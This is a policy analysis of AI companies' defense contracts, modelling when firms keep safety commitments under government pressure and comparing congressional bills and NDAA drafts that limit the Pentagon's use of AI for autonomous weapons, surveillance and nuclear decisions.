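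The freedom to walk away protects a company's commitments if refusing costs only the contract. A simple formula shows when it stops being enough. A company keeps a commitment when

V > D + p × L

where V is what the commitment is worth to the company, D is the direct sales it would lose by refusing, p is the chance that refusing also brings wider losses, and L is the size of those losses, all over the same period. V includes the business of customers who would leave if the company broke its promise, the cost of replacing staff who would resign, and whatever its leaders would pay to keep their word. Profits would be more exact than sales, but sales are easier to find.

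Suppose a company values its safety commitment at $500 million (V), its defense contract is worth $100 million (D), and wider losses would total $2 billion (L). If the buyer can only cancel the contract, refusing its demand costs $100 million and the company keeps its commitment. A 10 percent chance of wider losses raises the expected cost to $300 million, still below the commitment's value. At 20 percent, the two are equal. At 40 percent, the expected cost is $900 million, so the company gives way.

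If the chance of wider losses were 40 percent, the company would give way even if it sold nothing to the military, because its expected loss would be 40 percent of $2 billion, or $800 million. The buyer also gains more leverage from threats than from spending. Doubling its purchases adds $100 million to the cost of refusing, while raising the chance of wider losses by 10 percentage points adds $200 million.

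Anthropic's position was similar. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, and one of its executives put the possible wider losses at $2 billion or more, but the company still refused. Its leaders may have valued the two remaining limits very highly, or they may have doubted that the government could carry out its threat, and the formula is consistent with both explanations.

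Several things outside the contract change the result:

- **Courts** lower p. A company that expects a judge to suspend an unlawful boycott within weeks has less to fear from one.
- **Public opinion** can raise V. Tillipman reports that hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and that a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of the App Store.
- **Rivals** can lower V. Part of the value of a ban is that it prevents the banned use. If the government can get the same thing from someone else, as Rozenshtein expects, the ban prevents nothing and only keeps the company's own hands clean.

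The formula probably understates how much a company fears large losses. It treats a 10 percent chance of losing $2 billion as equal to a certain loss of $200 million, but a company that must pay most of its revenue to data center owners might not survive losing $2 billion. If a company worth $20 billion would go bankrupt, L is $20 billion, and a 10 percent chance of that is an expected loss of $2 billion. The formula also covers only one decision, and a company that gives in to one threat makes the next more likely by showing that threats work on it.

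A company may also be unable to walk away. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement. A company in that position can still refuse to sign new terms but can't be sure of ending the use it objects to.

### Whether a concession spreads and lasts

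The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that would extend the Pentagon's terms to the rest of the government. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use* quotes the clause as requiring an "irrevocable" license to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose". Tillipman adds that the clause would forbid a model to refuse requests because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. Under such a clause, a company selling a chatbot to a health agency would have to accept much the same terms as one supplying the Army.

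It is less clear that a concession to the Pentagon spreads to the products everyone else uses. Tillipman criticizes the use of contracts to govern military AI because a contract binds only the parties that sign it. For the same reason, a looser agreement with the Pentagon needn't change a company's public chatbot. Anthropic already had separate rules for its national security customers.

Dubach sees an industry-wide change. Meta opened its Llama models to defense agencies and contractors in November 2024, and OpenAI, which promised in 2015 to encourage its researchers to publish, stopped disclosing how its main models work. But OpenAI partly withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, years before its Pentagon agreements, so defense work can't have started OpenAI's move away from openness.

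Dubach argues that these changes last because of what companies spend on staff and buildings. A security clearance takes 243 days on average, and classified work needs its own hiring, facilities and security rules. Once a company has paid for all this, it has more to lose by leaving defense work. His comparison with Lockheed is less useful, because fighter jets have almost no commercial buyers, while most of what an AI company builds can serve other customers.

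Contract terms are easy to change. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote their surveillance clause within three days of signing. Rozenshtein complains that negotiated rules won't survive the next change of administration, but this applies to permissive rules as much as strict ones, and a new defense secretary could accept the limits that Hegseth rejected. The word "irrevocable" in the civilian draft is more worrying, because it could stop a company from withdrawing permission for models it had already supplied, whatever a later government thought.

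### The argument that military customers strengthen commitments

Military buyers have more reason than ordinary customers to demand models that are reliable and hard to steal, and Congress has put some of these demands into law. According to LawAI, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 includes a framework for assessing AI models, as well as physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI systems the Pentagon buys.

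The military doesn't always insist on reliability, however. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early testing the Maven targeting system correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In snow its accuracy fell to 30 percent. The Pentagon kept developing and using Maven despite these results, which may have been reasonable if analysts checked everything it identified. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that this year's budget request would cut funding for the Pentagon's independent test office by two-thirds.

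A buyer's tests may also miss what matters to everyone else. Just Security asks whether the tests in current bills would measure technical performance, military effectiveness, compliance with the law or protection of civilians. A system could pass the first two kinds of test and still fail to notice a school beside its target. The Navy's reactor had a similar problem, because its designers cared most about what a submarine needed. The argument is stronger for protecting model weights, because the military and the public both lose if someone steals them.

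Another claimed benefit is that companies learn from the military and can influence it. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements offered AI companies briefings on threats, and a company that knows who is trying to steal its models, and how, can defend them better. Outsiders can't judge how much this has helped, because the briefings are secret.

According to Tillipman, Altman told OpenAI's staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He said the Pentagon wanted the company's technical expertise but not its opinion on whether particular military actions were good ideas. On those terms, a supplier can warn that a model confuses ambulances with trucks, but not object to the campaign in which officers use it. Cooperating with the military also didn't protect Anthropic from punishment, though Rozenshtein describes it as the first leading AI company to put its model on classified networks. He thinks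 the punishment will discourage other companies from working with the military at all.

### Steady revenue and cheaper compute

The income that worries Dubach could also help safety. A company that can count on several years of payments has less need to rush out a model when a competitor releases one, and could use the time for testing. The Pentagon's move off Claude within a few months suggests that defense income isn't very steady. Even if it were, and the government also made computing cheaper, for instance through land or subsidies, it is not obvious whether the company would become more careful.

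Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of this problem. Companies compete to develop a powerful and possibly dangerous AI system:

1. Each company buys compute at a given price and divides it between making its system perform better and making it safer.
2. Its performance is P = B × (compute for performance)^β. Its chance of winning is its own performance divided by everyone's performance added together.
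3. Its safety is S = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ P^θ. S is the odds that the company does not cause a disaster, so S = 4 means 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance of safety.
4. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and every company bears a cost. Everyone pays for the compute they bought.

A and B measure how productive a company is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The most important number is θ. When it is above zero, a more capable system is harder to make safe, an effect researchers call the safety tax.

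Multiplying all of a company's compute by c multiplies S by c^(α − θβ), so more compute makes the company safer if α is greater than θβ and more dangerous if α is less than θβ. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, and that two identical companies each start with an 80 percent chance of causing no disaster. Compute then becomes cheaper, and each company buys four times as much and divides it in the same proportions as before.

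| | Chance that one company is safe | Chance that both are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 64% |
| After, if θ = 0.5 | 85% | 72% |
| After, if θ = 1.5 | 74% | 55% |

In the full model, the companies also change how they divide their compute. Jensen and colleagues found that when companies are identical, cheaper compute raises safety if θ is less than α/β and lowers it if θ is greater. In this example, the threshold is θ = 1.

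If only one company gets the subsidy, the effect depends on how large the subsidy is. A subsidy large enough to leave rivals practically unable to compete lets the favored company stop racing and spend heavily on safety, and the chance of disaster falls toward zero. A smaller subsidy can make things worse, because the race continues with more compute.

Subsidizing the more careful company doesn't always help either. Suppose one company expects a disaster to hurt it far more than its rival expects to be hurt. If the careful company gets the subsidy and pulls ahead, the rival may cut corners to keep up. Subsidizing the rival can be safer, because it has less reason to cut corners once it is ahead, and the careful company won't cut as many to catch up. But if only the winner can cause a disaster and one company wrongly thinks safety is very easy to achieve, it is better to subsidize the other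 one.

Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model for many sets of numbers but did not prove them in general. Companies in the model make one decision and can't drop out of the race. The result for a very large subsidy also assumes that a company wants better performance only to win. Real AI companies earn more from better models even without a rival, so they might keep racing alone.

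Defense money is far too small to be the subsidy that ends a race, since it has paid for perhaps 1 percent of the current buildout. The Pentagon also spreads its classified work over eight suppliers, which is closer to making compute slightly cheaper for everyone. The effect on safety then depends on θ, which nobody has measured well. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which training for helpfulness and for harmlessness improved similarly as models grew. This suggests a low θ, but the study concerns how chatbots behave, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

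The model doesn't include use restrictions. A company could spend half its compute on safety and still let an army use its AI for anything. It could also ban surveillance while spending little on safety, since the ban takes almost no compute and does nothing to stop an AI model from failing or leaking.

### Who should set limits on the use of force

Some people think it is right for companies to give up their use restrictions. Rozenshtein argues that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then decide which missions it could fly. He also imagines a future president whose AI supplier refuses to help process asylum claims or enforce civil rights laws. People who like Anthropic's limits might not like that supplier's, and voters can remove a president but not a chief executive.

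The argument is about who has the authority to set limits, so it doesn't imply that safety will improve. A company could follow it by removing all its restrictions, and the public would then be safe only if the government's rules were good.

Those rules have gaps. Rozenshtein himself shares Amodei's concern that surveillance law predates AI. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that the main limit on autonomous weapons is Pentagon policy, which calls for "appropriate" human judgment without defining "appropriate." The government has said that the term is flexible and that its meaning can vary between weapons and kinds of warfare. According to Liang, President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the policy on June 5, 2026. "Any lawful use" therefore lets the military work under weapons rules it writes itself. The fighter jet argument is a good reason for Congress to set limits, but it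 does little to justify dropping the companies' limits before Congress has done so.

### Four remedies compared

Limits set by law would apply to every supplier and survive a change of government. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, and what companies must or must not build into them. Such a law would also end the bargaining in the formula above. If it barred every company from selling the Pentagon a system for mass surveillance of Americans, a company that refused to build one would not lose business to its rivals, and officials would have no lawful reason to threaten it.

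Agencies can write standard contract terms without waiting for Congress, and those terms could set the same limits for every supplier. At present, however, both the Pentagon's clause and the civilian draft remove limits. Enforcement is also weak. Tillipman explains that even under ordinary federal contracts, a company in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek payment later. That payment would not undo any surveillance carried out in the meantime.

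Having several suppliers lets the military drop a model that performs badly, but also makes it harder for any one supplier to insist on limits, as with the eight companies on its classified networks.

**Outside testing** can check promises that the public can't. It can show that a model fails in snow or that its weights are easy to steal, but it doesn't help when the concern is a lawful use that works as intended. Testing also helps only if buyers act on the results. Agencies that asked for secure computers under the Orange Book often waived the requirement when a cheaper machine was available.

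| Remedy | Use restrictions | Testing and security | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Same limits for every supplier | Can require tests before purchase | Vague wording and waivers |
| Standard contract terms | Same limits for all who sign, if the clause contains any | Can require security measures | The government writes them, and remedies come late |
| Several suppliers | Weaker, as rivals offer looser terms | Buyer can drop a bad model | Suppliers may compete by promising less |
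| Outside testing | No effect | Finds faults the company missed or hid | Needs staff, access and a buyer who cares |

Law and outside testing complement each other best, because a law can limit use and also bar the Pentagon from buying systems that haven't passed a test. Having several suppliers would also help under such a law, because they would compete under the same rules.

### What Congress has proposed

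Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the first of this year's main bills in March. The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) would ban three uses of AI by the Pentagon:

- launching or detonating a nuclear weapon;
- monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people in the United States without a specific legal basis for each person or group;
- using lethal force through autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

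The surveillance ban applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", so it would cover records that the Pentagon buys from data brokers. It also applies whether or not anyone intended to monitor Americans, while critics faulted OpenAI's contract for depending on intent. The weapons ban is looser because it uses the undefined word "appropriate" from the Pentagon's policy.

The bill would also let the defense secretary waive the weapons ban for a particular system for up to a year, and renew the waiver any number of times, after certifying extraordinary circumstances. The secretary would have to certify that the system departs from its commander's intent no more often than trained people doing the same job. This standard limits the error rate, but the number of errors could still rise. If operators and a machine each make mistakes in 5 strikes out of 100, and the machine makes it possible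 to carry out 1,000 strikes instead of 100, mistakes rise from 5 to 50.

Other senators followed in June with the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), from Kirsten Gillibrand of New York. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reported that the bill would bar most fully autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons. The bill would also ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets and, according to MeriTalk, require senior officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI.

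Adam Schiff's bill, the HALO Act, has the most comprehensive testing rules, according to Just Security. The Pentagon would have to test weapons with a realistic number of civilians present, however it bought them. The requirement would therefore cover AI companies' prototype agreements, which fall outside many of the usual rules. A bipartisan bill from Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would have the Pentagon study whether relying on AI erodes soldiers' skills.

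Most of these bills depend on a person being in control, but Just Security found that none fully defines what control requires. It cites a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief that a version of Grok had contributed to work in the Maven system that sent over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. If ten teams had shared the work equally, each would have had less than half an hour per target to check the intelligence, look for civilians and decide whether to strike. A law could require human approval and still leave people too little time to evaluate each target.

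The Senate Armed Services Committee put milder rules into its draft of the annual defense authorization act, which it finished on June 10. Liang reports that the text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control. The weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it would not ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting, and it is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic bills. Rocco notes in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the Pentagon would also have to verify AI models and assess their effects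 on privacy.

The draft would have the independent test office, whose budget the administration wants to cut, check that these weapons work in realistic conditions. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it aimed to regulate autonomous weapons rather than stop them.

The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It requires the department to update its directive on autonomous weapons and to consider many of the same issues. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy and considers the House generally friendlier to industry.

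Slotkin told NOTUS that controversial provisions wouldn't have reached the committee's basic text, and she took the inclusion of limits as a sign that both parties wanted some. Limits in a committee draft still have to survive negotiations between the two chambers. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong limits in the final act. That month a bipartisan group of senators also proposed reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). Because the guidance would be voluntary, any company could do less than its rivals.

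The research title of the December 8 U.S. House text of the act includes a pilot program for automated data security tools for AI systems. Neither that title nor the procurement title has a section on human control of weapons. This is weak evidence that lawmakers dropped the limits, because they could be elsewhere in the act. Last year's act put its main AI committee in section 1535, far from both titles. If the final act leaves the limits out, the rules for the Pentagon's use of AI will still depend on contracts that few people can read and a directive that the Pentagon is rewriting.
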